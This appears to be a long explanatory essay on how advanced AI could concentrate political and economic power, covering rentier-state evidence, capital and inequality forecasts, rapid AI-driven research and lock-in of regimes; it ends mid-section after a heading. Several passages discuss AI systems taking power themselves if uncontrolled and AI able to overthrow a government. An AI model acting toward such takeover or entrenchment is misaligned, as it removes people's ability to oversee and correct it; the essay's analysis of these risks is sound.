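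A common objection is that people will always want some human services, such as teaching. Drago and Laine reply that parents may want human teachers, but nobody powerful would have a reason to fund the schools. They fear that existing power structures could become "permanent and frozen".

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, similarly expects elites to have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, though he presents this as an unlikely worst case. He adds that people may stop learning difficult skills if they cannot compete with machines. Human productivity could then collapse, and the promised boom might never happen.

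*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this outcome could come about without anyone wanting it. In its scenario, companies hand decisions to AI because their competitors do. Ministries use AI to draft laws, and politicians ask it to explain existing ones. Companies that profit from automation lobby for more of it and shape public opinion in its favour. People still vote and shop, but their choices have less and less effect. Eventually even presidents and chief executives may be unable to change course, because they rely on AI systems for information and to carry out their orders.

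Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative kind, people stay rich and comfortable while losing their say over where society is going. In the absolute kind, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment could increase personal freedom for a time while long-run options shrank, and people might not object until they could no longer do anything about it.

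The three versions call for different remedies. If the danger is a ruler's choice, a constitution that restrains elites could work. If the danger comes from competition, one country's constitution would not be enough, and governments would need agreements with their rivals or some way to keep people economically valuable. If it comes from drift, people would also have to keep understanding their institutions well enough to notice when they had lost control.

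The drift version is the hardest to test, because society might look well run at every stage. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Mass unemployment, for example, might lead people to restrict the technology while they still could. But a backlash takes time to organise, so faster progress makes the assumption more plausible.

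States are still far from being able to do without workers. Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Governments also still get most of their revenue from taxes other than corporate taxes, which supplied only 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, according to Drago and Laine. They suggest watching that share for signs of the "intelligence curse".

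### What oil does to democracy

Some governments already get much of their money without taxing workers. Political scientists call them rentier states, and most of them sell oil. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, including the Arabian oil states that Przeworski and Limongi had left out. After adjusting for income, religion and earlier democracy scores, he estimated that relying on oil exports as much as Nigeria or Kuwait did would lower a country's score by 1.5 points on a ten-point democracy scale.

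The estimated damage was greater in poor countries. If a country of 20 million people with an initial income of $800 per head began exporting $10 billion of oil a year, its democracy score would fall by 0.93 points in five years, even after allowing for the benefit of higher income. At $8,000 per head, it would fall by only 0.16. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. This fits the dependence theory, because farming employs more people and the money usually goes to private sellers.

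Ross considered several explanations for oil's effect on democracy. Governments with oil can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say in how officials spend the money. They can buy support with jobs and contracts, and they can afford larger security forces. Their economies can also grow without the mass education and skilled jobs that are important in modernisation theory. When Ross added taxes to his model, the effect of oil shrank by 17%, so low taxes may account for part of it. But the link between taxes and democracy disappeared when he measured taxes two or three years earlier instead of one.

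Oil's effect in Ross's study was also no longer statistically significant once he compared each country with its own past. Acemoglu and colleagues later found the same weakness in studies of income. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo examined this problem using data going back to 1800, and found no sign that countries became more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources. Bad government may instead lead countries to depend on oil, because they fail to develop other industries.

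Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The big oil change*, divided Haber and Menaldo's data by period. They concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but that oil had clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. In the 1970s many governments nationalised their oil industries and began to collect profits that foreign companies had previously kept. Ranjit Lall reached the same conclusion as Andersen and Ross after using statistical estimates to fill gaps in the data, although another reanalysis found the post-1980 result fragile. If Andersen and Ross are right, their finding favours the dependence theory, because oil mattered politically only once rulers received the money.

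Another test of the theory is what happens when oil income falls. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Democracy was spreading in much of the world anyway, but after 15 years these countries' democracy scores had risen by an average of nine percentage points more than the general trend.

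Oil therefore seems to make countries less likely to leave dictatorship. In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer. There is much less evidence that it turns established democracies into dictatorships.

### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials, working courts and a critical press when it discovered oil in 1969. Oil now supplies about 30% of state revenue, and the country has saved more than $1.7 trillion in a public investment fund, or over $300,000 per resident. Drago and Laine think Norway truly escaped the resource curse but doubt that many countries could do the same, since few are as well governed as Norway was.

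Dictatorships with similar oil wealth have also treated their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per head a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109. Omanis became much healthier without gaining the power to replace their ruler. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made this comparison, think rulers provide welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that even this incentive would survive advances in AI, because better surveillance and armed drones could remove the threat.

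In Latin America, oil may even have helped democracy. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by the political scientist Thad Dunning, who found that oil-rich countries in the region were more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies. Dunning's explanation is that the rich fear voters less when the government can pay for public services with oil revenue instead of taxes on the wealthy. AI revenue might not have this effect, since voters would have to get it from the rich owners of AI companies.

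Even the most oil-dependent rulers need human soldiers and officials. Oil states are therefore evidence about governments that don't need their people's taxes, but not about governments that don't need their labour or obedience either. Oil also runs out, and that decline helped make those 33 countries more democratic. AI revenue need never run out, so a regime that lived on it might never face a similar decline.

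### When capital can do all the work

Whether citizens keep any economic power would depend on who owned the machines. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel think this was not true in the past but probably will be in the future.

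They argue that capital, meaning machines, buildings and other productive things apart from labour, has so far needed people to use it. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands. As the rich bought more equipment, each extra piece earned less and workers became more valuable, which limited inequality. A robot that can do any job needs no worker, so its owner can keep adding robots without running out of people to use them.

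Economists measure how easily capital can replace labour by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model in which capital initially earns 40% of all income and labour 60%,

capital income ÷ labour income = (40/60) × *k*<sup>(σ − 1)/σ</sup>

where *k* is the amount of capital per worker, as a multiple of the starting amount. The table gives labour's share of income as capital accumulates and technology stays the same.

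| Capital per worker | Hard to replace workers (σ = 0.5) | Easy to replace workers (σ = 2) | Capital can do all work equally well (σ infinite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 times | 75% | 51% | 43% |
| 4 times | 86% | 43% | 27% |
| 16 times | 96% | 27% | 9% |
| 64 times | 99% | 16% | 2% |

Most estimates of σ for the past are below 1. Inventors kept finding ways to save labour, which let each worker use more equipment, so labour's share did not rise as it does in the first column.

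Wages can rise or hold steady while workers' share of income falls. In the middle column, wages nearly quadruple by the last row. In the final column they stay the same, because a worker can never earn more than it costs to use a machine for the same job. If everyone earns the same wage, a person who owns nothing goes from 60% of the average income to about 2%, even though their own income does not fall.

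The effect on inequality is large because capital ownership is much more unequal than wages. On the Gini scale, 0 means that everyone has the same and 1 means that one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put the United States at 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest national income figure on record is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. If capital earned all income and everyone owned the same mix of it, the American income figure would rise to about 0.75. It would probably go higher, because poorer households hold much of their wealth in housing, which does little to build or run robots.

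Trammell and Patel expect the gap to keep growing after that. Fortunes have tended to break up because heirs spend them or new entrepreneurs overtake them. After full automation, the entrepreneurs would be machines that the rich own, and trusts could stop heirs from spending too much. Poor countries could no longer catch up by combining cheap labour with foreign equipment. Without strong redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when automation arrived, or to whichever of their heirs saved the most. Ownership would then be locked in, even if governments changed.

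### Objections to the inequality forecast

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that labour's share may fall but thinks Trammell and Patel's conclusion is too extreme. Labour's share would approach zero only if machines matched people at every task or kept accumulating forever. Accumulation stops once another machine would earn too little to be worth buying, and rapid progress makes this happen sooner by making equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want a 3% return, each new machine must earn more than 33% a year, however many already exist. Albrecht thinks capital's share could settle at 70% or 80%, which would leave workers with some bargaining power.

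Other critics question the assumption that property rights would survive. Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, finds it contradictory to imagine that AI can do everything while property law stays the same. He also notes that people found new kinds of valuable work after machines replaced most farm labour. In a comment on the original essay, one of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that AI systems would end up owning most capital, because they would understand new investments better than people could. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that economic debates of this kind often rest on unstated assumptions that may be false.

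These objections weaken the forecast that today's richest families will own the future, but not all of them make ordinary people safer. If a government or a group of AI systems took over the capital, its current owners would lose their fortunes and most other people would still have no economic power.

### Can voters tax and own the machines?

The most direct reply to the dependence theory is that people can vote without working. As long as elections decide who governs, a majority can tax capital or have the state buy a share of it. In the last row of the table's final column, a 10% tax on capital income would raise more than four times total wages, if the tax had not slowed accumulation. At the starting point it would raise only one-fifteenth of total wages. Trammell and Patel also think redistribution would become easier to justify, because high taxes would no longer discourage hard work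 and most large incomes would come from inheritance or investment.

But capital can move abroad. Suppose an investor with equal amounts in two countries puts all new investment into the one with lower taxes. At a 5% return, it takes about a decade for that country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the other. At 100%, it takes a year or less. Today a tax haven with few workers can attract only so many factories, but robots could run more of them there. Trammell and Patel therefore consider a global tax on capital essentially the only way to limit inequality, though they admit it would be hard to agree on.

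Albrecht argues that even a global tax could hurt workers, because savers would build fewer machines and wages would fall. This objection is good while people still work alongside machines, but weaker if machines can fully replace them, because wages would then no longer depend on how much capital there is. The tax would slow growth, but it could still leave most people better off. The best policy may therefore change as automation advances.

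### Does cheap AI strengthen citizens as well?

Garfinkel's argument also leaves out what citizens could do with AI of their own. A person with a capable assistant could start a business, fight a lawsuit or organise a campaign without a large organisation's help. Drago and Laine want developers to build decentralised technology that keeps people economically useful. They concede that spreading powerful tools widely would also help people who want to cause havoc, and that this danger would give governments a reason to centralise control.

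Trammell and Patel suggest that people can have power because they can destroy things, even if nobody needs them to produce anything. They compare political power to physical fitness, which used to be a by-product of work and which people now maintain by going to the gym. Societies might find deliberate ways to keep power widely shared. In the same comment on their essay, the *Gradual Disempowerment* researcher replies that weapons such as engineered viruses threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. A government that feared its citizens' weapons would also have a reason to want fewer citizens.

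Cheap AI would probably help citizens most against officials who still have to obey courts and win elections. It would help less against a government that controlled the data centres and could switch off its opponents' assistants. It also would not replace soldiers' power to refuse orders, since a citizen with an AI assistant has no comparable power to stop an army of machines.

### Will institutions outlast the need for workers?

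The dependence theory cannot fully explain how states treat retired people. They do little paid work and no military service, yet rich democracies spend huge sums on their pensions and health care. Retired people vote in large numbers, and younger people expect to grow old themselves. The example is only partly reassuring, because pensioners live among workers and soldiers who would object if the government mistreated their parents.

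Democratic institutions also create people who want to keep them. *Why Democracies Survive*, which examines evidence from 1920 to 2019, finds that competition between parties tends to sustain itself, and that even determined demagogues have struggled to stop it, whether or not a country is rich. Democracies in decline have more often survived than broken down. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, estimated that the United States had a far lower risk of democratic breakdown than any democracy that had failed. V-Dem has since stopped classifying the country as a liberal democracy, so such estimates may miss some kinds of decline.

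Both studies also find that economic development protects democracy. This finding is hard to apply to an automated economy, because every rich democracy so far has had a population that was wealthy and whose work was needed. Automation might strengthen the protection if it exists because comfortable people have little to gain from a coup, but would remove it if it exists because rulers need skilled workers. Von Knebel (2026) warns in *Tearing at the Seams?* that modern democracy grew out of an unusual set of conditions that may not last.

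Norway's experience makes it plausible that strong institutions can survive when a state at least partly stops depending on its workers, but Norway had time to adapt. It created its investment fund in 1990, 21 years after discovering oil, and made the first deposit in 1996. A country that automated most of its economy in five years would have to decide who owned the new capital when the companies collecting the profits were already rich enough to influence the decision. Voters would be in a much stronger position if they secured a share of that capital before governments stopped needing their work.

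## A century of invention in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that once AI can do the work of human researchers, it will probably produce as much technological progress in less than ten years as a hundred years would bring at the recent pace. Norway had more than twenty years to decide what to do with its oil money, and they think governments may have much less time to adapt to AI.

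One thought experiment places all the inventions of 1925 to 2025 in the decade after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts walk on the Moon in 1929. If politics also ran ten times as fast, the Second World War would last about seven months and the Cuban missile crisis 31 hours. President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within a day, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

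If everything sped up equally, including people's thoughts, history would take the same course in less time. Problems arise when some things stay slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold speedup to a world where technology advances at its usual pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Many institutions also keep to fixed timetables. During the Covid pandemic, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because they had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. At ten times the pace of progress, a month's delay would matter as much as ten months' delay does now. A four-year presidential term would contain forty years' worth of new technology, and voters would have to wait until it ended to change the government.

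MacAskill and Moorhouse think such rapid progress could bring much longer healthy lives and enormous wealth, and they do not say it would be worse overall than slow progress. They worry that people would have to make hard-to-reverse decisions before understanding them.

### How research could speed up tenfold

The argument starts from how fast human and AI research effort are growing. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that developers were cutting the cost of running a model of a given ability about tenfold each year, while the computing power available for running models grew 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let developers run 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before. Once AI's research effort matched humanity's, AI would soon be doing nearly all the research.

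A larger research workforce does not produce proportionally more progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work and the easiest discoveries come first. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard model from the economics of growth to allow for this:

growth rate of technology = α · *S*<sup>λ</sup> · *A*<sup>−β</sup>

Here *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75 to allow for duplicated work and β at 2.4 to allow for discoveries becoming harder. Speeding up progress tenfold then takes about 21.5 times as much research effort (10<sup>1/0.75</sup>). Keeping up that pace takes 40% more effort each year. Over ten years, effort has to multiply by about 620, a little less than doubling every year.

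Their cautious scenario easily exceeds this. It assumes that developers can no longer make training runs bigger once AI catches up with human researchers. Each year, algorithms improve 2.5-fold and the computing power for running models doubles, so research effort grows fivefold, or about ten-million-fold over a decade. In the model, that produces more than 300 years' worth of progress.

Research also needs laboratories, materials and time, and nobody can run a ten-year drug trial in one year. To be safe, MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose these obstacles raise the required increase in AI research effort to 10,000-fold, still only a thousandth of the increase in their cautious scenario. They add that AI could design much better experiments and replace some with simulations. Rapid progress in mathematics and computing could also make up for slow progress in medicine.

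That last point helps with the average rate of progress but less with politics, because a century of new mathematics would not by itself help anybody stay in power. The model also extrapolates far beyond its data. The effective number of researchers rose roughly twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, and nobody has seen what happens when research effort rises ten-million-fold in a decade. Still, even if the cautious scenario is wrong by a large factor, progress could be very fast. The assumption that AI will soon be able to do nearly all of a researcher's thinking is more open to doubt.

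### Is AI already speeding itself up?

Progress could be faster still if AI improved the software that makes AI. Most inventions help to improve themselves only briefly. The first successful office photocopier, the Xerox 914 of 1959, must have saved time for the engineers who designed its successor, but the effect quickly faded. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought there was about an even chance that each improvement in AI software would lead to another at least as large.

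Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculated what this would take. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computers stopped growing. In their model it happens if

return to research × effect of AI capability on research × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

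They put the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of AI algorithms and the effort to improve them have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. They estimate the last term at 6.5, which means that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. To keep the process going, those 4.5 points have to roughly double research productivity, an increase of about 15% for each point.

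The actual gain per point so far is probably below 9%. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a 9% gain per point (4<sup>1/16</sup> ≈ 1.09). For a gain of 15% per point, they would have had to become more than nine times as productive.

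Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely too high, because it comes from engineers' own impressions. A survey of technical workers by the evaluation group METR found gains of between 1.4 and 2 times, which over the same 16 points would be only 2–4% per point. But these are averages, and the recent gain could be higher. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the latest gain would be 19% per point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is increasing, but they found almost no direct evidence and want AI companies to publish more.

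The companies' own accounts differ. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. It attributed the unusual strength of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment. Yet The News International reported that one of the lab's leaders, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told an interviewer in late November that AI helping to build its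 successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

Google DeepMind's two statements can both be true. If improvements become harder to find, AI's help may keep progress steady when it would otherwise slow. A steady index would then show that the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining, but not that AI was contributing little.

Forecasters have also given very different estimates, partly because they were answering different questions. In a METR study published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the effective computing power behind AI would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, told the podcaster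 Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that he sees a one-in-three chance that, unless developers slow down, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

A century of progress in a decade does not require self-sustaining acceleration, which is absent from MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious scenario. Such acceleration might not be sufficient either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising code whose performance a computer can measure, from the broader abilities that most of the economy needs. AI might improve rapidly at narrow tasks but more slowly at the rest. Some gains are also limited. A program running at half its maximum efficiency can at most double its speed. Shortages of data or computing power might also end the acceleration. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre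 projects in the first three months of 2026.

On this evidence, AI progress was probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration by mid-2026, but it may have been fairly close. A tenfold speed-up in technological progress as a whole is less certain, because it also depends on laboratories, factories and regulators. But it is likely enough to justify taking its political effects seriously.

### How a small lead could become decisive

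A head start matters more when growth is faster. If two otherwise identical economies grow at 3% a year, the one that started a year earlier is only 3% larger. But if AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, a year's lead means 25 times as much effort, and even a three-month lead means more than twice as much. MacAskill, writing for Forethought, expects this effect to make one country or alliance far more powerful than all the others. By contrast, no country now earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*.

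Factories could widen the gap. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a $100,000 robot could do $250,000 worth of manual work a year, because it could work almost around the clock. After running costs, it would earn roughly twice its price each year. At that rate of return, a country that reinvested half of its robots' earnings would double its robot workforce every year, while a country that reinvested a quarter would increase it by 50%. If both started with the same number of robots, the first would have over four times as many as the second after five years. At a more ordinary return of 10%, the gap would be only about 13%. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian governments would pull ahead, because they can make people save more and can ignore environmental rules.

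Whoever leads in research may still be unable or unwilling to dominate everyone else, though. Ten times the research effort brings much less than ten times the progress if researchers duplicate one another's work. Rivals can also catch up by copying or stealing. Christiano warned Patel that China could steal a superintelligent system in the middle of an intelligence explosion. He considers this dangerous because it would make slowing down harder, but it would also stop one country from having the system to itself. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not use that advantage to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

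### Slow checks and lasting emergencies

Power could also become more concentrated within a country. Courts, legislatures and newspapers restrain leaders partly by investigating what they have done, and investigations take time. If technology moved ten times as fast, a two-year court case about a government's use of AI would span twenty years of invention at today's pace. If rulings always came too late to matter, a leader could escape the courts' restraint without abolishing them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that rapid change could give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to take control of institutions.

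A burst of invention could also give governments good reasons to demand emergency powers. New inventions might make biological weapons widely available, for example, or help extremists spread unusually persuasive ideologies. MacAskill notes in his essay for Forethought that widespread surveillance could reduce such dangers while protecting the people in charge. They could sincerely intend it to be temporary when they introduce it, then find it too useful to give up.

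Emergency measures have often outlasted their original purpose. Taiwan's government, for example, kept martial law for 38 years. But governments sometimes give such powers up. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939, at the start of the Second World War, and scrapped them in 1952, soon after senior judges criticised the police for demanding them routinely. Ending them took seven years of peace and courts that could embarrass the government. During a burst of invention, new threats might keep appearing before the previous emergency had ended, giving officials fresh reasons to keep their powers.

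### Dividing up space too early

Some decisions might be impossible to reverse even with good courts and plenty of time. The largest is who owns other star systems. MacAskill calculates for Forethought that the Sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each spacecraft could carry an AGI and tiny robots able to build an industrial base on arrival. If industry grew as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, somebody might be able to launch such spacecraft surprisingly soon after the intelligence explosion.

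The first claims to star systems could last indefinitely if the systems are much easier to defend than to attack. Defenders would have an advantage because an invasion fleet would take years or centuries to arrive, and they could use a whole star's energy against it. Any way of dividing up the stars would then permanently favour somebody. A first-come, first-served rule would give nearly everything to the groups that were most powerful at the time of the first launches, while an auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Even a carefully designed scheme could contain a mistake that nobody could later correct, although owners could still trade systems or give them away.

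Nobody knows whether star systems would be easy to defend. Until technological maturity, attackers might invent better weapons while defenders failed to improve their defenses. The law is also unsettled. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but a 2015 American law lets companies own what they extract there.

Humanity has little reason to hurry to settle the galaxy. Toby Ord estimates that each year of delay loses about one part in five billion of what humanity could reach, so waiting a century would lose only about one part in fifty million. The pressure to move early comes from rivalry, because each group may fear that another will launch first. Almost nothing can overtake a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light, so a single early launch could foreclose many long-run options that waiting would have kept open.

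### How likely is rule by a tiny group?

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post for Forethought's newsletter, gives the most direct estimate, a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

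Heads of government are involved in most of this risk. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company's leader add up to about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and stop it. These numbers have wide ranges. They come from the author's intuitions and a simple model based on more detailed intuitions, and the model cannot make them more reliable than its inputs.

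The overall probability falls to about 10% if superintelligence has a 90% chance of arriving this century and developers have an even chance of learning to control it. But if they fail to control it, AI systems might take power themselves. Christiano told Patel that he did not think any single current approach was more likely than not to let people control superintelligence.

Some of this risk would remain even if progress were slower. A president with an army of obedient machines could misuse it whether the machines took five years or fifty to develop. Slower progress would mainly give other people more time to notice the danger and demand safeguards, and rival countries more time to catch up. It would reduce the risk most in cases that depended on surprise or a brief lead.

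### Lock-in escape velocity

A government could gain the means to rule indefinitely after it takes power. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can be fairly sure of ruling for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then use those 20 to secure another 40. A group reaches what he calls lock-in escape velocity when it can use each period in power to secure a longer one, and so stay in power indefinitely.

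Whether a regime reaches that point depends on how quickly its risk of falling shrinks. Suppose the risk is 10% in its first term. The table shows the regime's chance of surviving later terms if the risk stays at 10%, if it shrinks slowly (to half of 10% in the second term, a third of 10% in the third, and so on), or if it halves every term.

| Terms completed | Risk stays at 10% | Risk shrinks slowly | Risk halves every term |
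|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 79% | 82% |
| 10 | 35% | 74% | 81% |
| 20 | 12% | 69% | 81% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 59% | 81% |
| Forever | 0% | 0% | 81% |

If the risk stays constant, the regime is certain to fall eventually. If the risk starts at 10% and halves every term, the regime has about an 81% chance of lasting forever (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …). As long as no single term makes its fall certain, a regime has some chance of lasting forever only if its risks add up to a finite total. When the risk halves every term, the total (10% + 5% + 2.5% + …) never exceeds 20%. In the middle column, the risk also keeps shrinking, but the total grows without limit, so the regime is certain to fall eventually.

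When the risk halves every term, nearly all the danger to the regime comes early. Once it has survived five terms, its chance of lasting forever is more than 99%, so people who want to remove it have only a few terms to act. The starting risk also makes a large difference. A regime whose risk of falling starts at 50% and halves every term has only about a 29% chance of lasting forever.

Longer terms can produce something close to lock-in even if the risk per term stays the same. If each term is twice as long as the one before, as in MacAskill's example, ten terms starting with a ten-year one last 10,230 years. A regime with a constant 10% risk of falling each term would be certain to fall eventually, but it would have a 35% chance of surviving that long.

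Some risks, such as an attack by an outsider or an unforeseen mistake, may be impossible to reduce below a certain level. If the risk of a regime ending could never fall below 0.1% per decade, even a regime that reached this minimum would last about another 10,000 years on average and would not be permanent.

Historical evidence for the idea is limited. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, the political scientists Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle found that leaders became less likely to lose power the longer they had held it. This may be partly because weak leaders fall early, leaving those who were safer from the start. Rulers also grow old, so to keep lowering its risk of losing power for centuries, a regime would need new ways to solve the problem of succession, such as much longer lives or AI systems that kept its goals.

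A fast burst of invention could supply those tools within the first few terms. At ten times the usual speed, a five-year term would bring fifty years' worth of new technology and surprises. Some inventions could help a regime's opponents, so its risk of losing power might rise before it fell. The danger of the regime entrenching itself would be greatest after the burst, when it still had the tools for staying in power but few disruptive inventions were left to discover.

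### Can oversight speed up too?

AI could also help people keep up with faster change. In *AI and democracy* (2026), the economist Lionel Page suggests that citizens could use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026) accepts that AI gives authoritarian leaders speed, scale and efficiency but argues that it also helps activists organise and makes corruption much harder to hide. With good AI assistants, a court might finish a case in a week instead of a year.

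MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to build such AI tools in advance and remove rules that needlessly stop officials from using them. They still expect human brains and institutional timetables to limit how fast people can make good decisions. An AI can summarise ten thousand pages for a legislator in seconds, but legislators also have to understand the issue, bargain and persuade their voters. It also matters who gets the tools first, because a president can order ministries to adopt a system, whereas opposition parties, judges and local newspapers each have to find the money for one and decide to trust it.

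Some preparation therefore has to happen before the burst. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that agreements to share power after AGI may be possible only if people make them early. A country or company is more willing to promise to share when it does not yet know whether it will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose spreading data centres and the supply of advanced chips across several democracies so that no single government controls them all. Legislatures could decide now that any emergency powers over AI will expire after a few months unless they vote to renew them.

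### Will adoption be slow enough to help?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that society will change as quickly as AI does. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing new AI methods, building useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them. They expect adoption to take decades, especially where mistakes could kill people. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity, because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor achieved little until owners also redesigned buildings and reorganised work.

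This is a strong objection to the idea that the whole economy could go through a century of change in ten years. It is a weaker reason not to worry about lock-in, because a government could entrench itself before most hospitals and factories adopt AI. It may need only the police, the army and a few data centres, and it can order them to use it. Chinese police, for instance, were quick to buy facial recognition. If security agencies adopt AI quickly, slow adoption by courts and parliaments makes the imbalance between them worse.

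Slow adoption would help much more if armies were slow too, because an army that needs soldiers depends on people who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Generals may distrust weapons they cannot test in a real war. But competition between armies would push them to adopt sooner, since a general who waited forty years to be sure might face an enemy who had not waited.

### Can societies favour defensive technology?

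Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the kind of technology matters more than the overall speed of progress. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), he argues for accelerating inventions that make it easier for people to protect themselves than to harm or control others. Better vaccines and air filters would make engineered diseases less dangerous. More secure software would make cyberattacks harder, and encryption would protect private messages from governments as well as criminals.

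Such inventions could weaken one of the main routes from rapid progress to lock-in. If air filters already stopped most engineered diseases from spreading, a government would have less excuse for monitoring every laboratory and home. But favouring defence is difficult when developers cannot tell in advance how people will use their work. An AI that finds weaknesses in software helps both programmers trying to repair them and attackers trying to exploit them, and the outcome depends on who acts first.

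In the same essay for Forethought, MacAskill warns that if countries could always defend their territory, the balance of power might never change again. One tyrant would find it harder to conquer such a world, which lowers the entry rate into global lock-in. But a tyrant who already ruled a country would be safe from foreign armies, which lowers that country's exit rate. Defences that individuals can use against disease, fraud or unlawful searches avoid most of this problem, because they protect people without making their rulers harder to remove.

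## An institution run by AI whose goals do not change

A regime with strong defences against foreign armies would still be vulnerable to its own generals, the death of its founder or a change of heart among its officials. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove all these dangers. They think an institution run by AGI could pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

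To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution needs a yearly risk of ending as low as about one in 1.4 million. In Przeworski and Limongi's data, about one in 18 of the richer dictatorships ended each year.

Imagine a world government whose charter has two rules: every adult has one vote, and nobody may build a weapon that could destroy a city. Its founders want both rules to last as long as civilisation does. These aims are fairly benign, but a dictator who wanted permanent obedience could use the same methods.

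### How AGI could remove the usual causes of collapse

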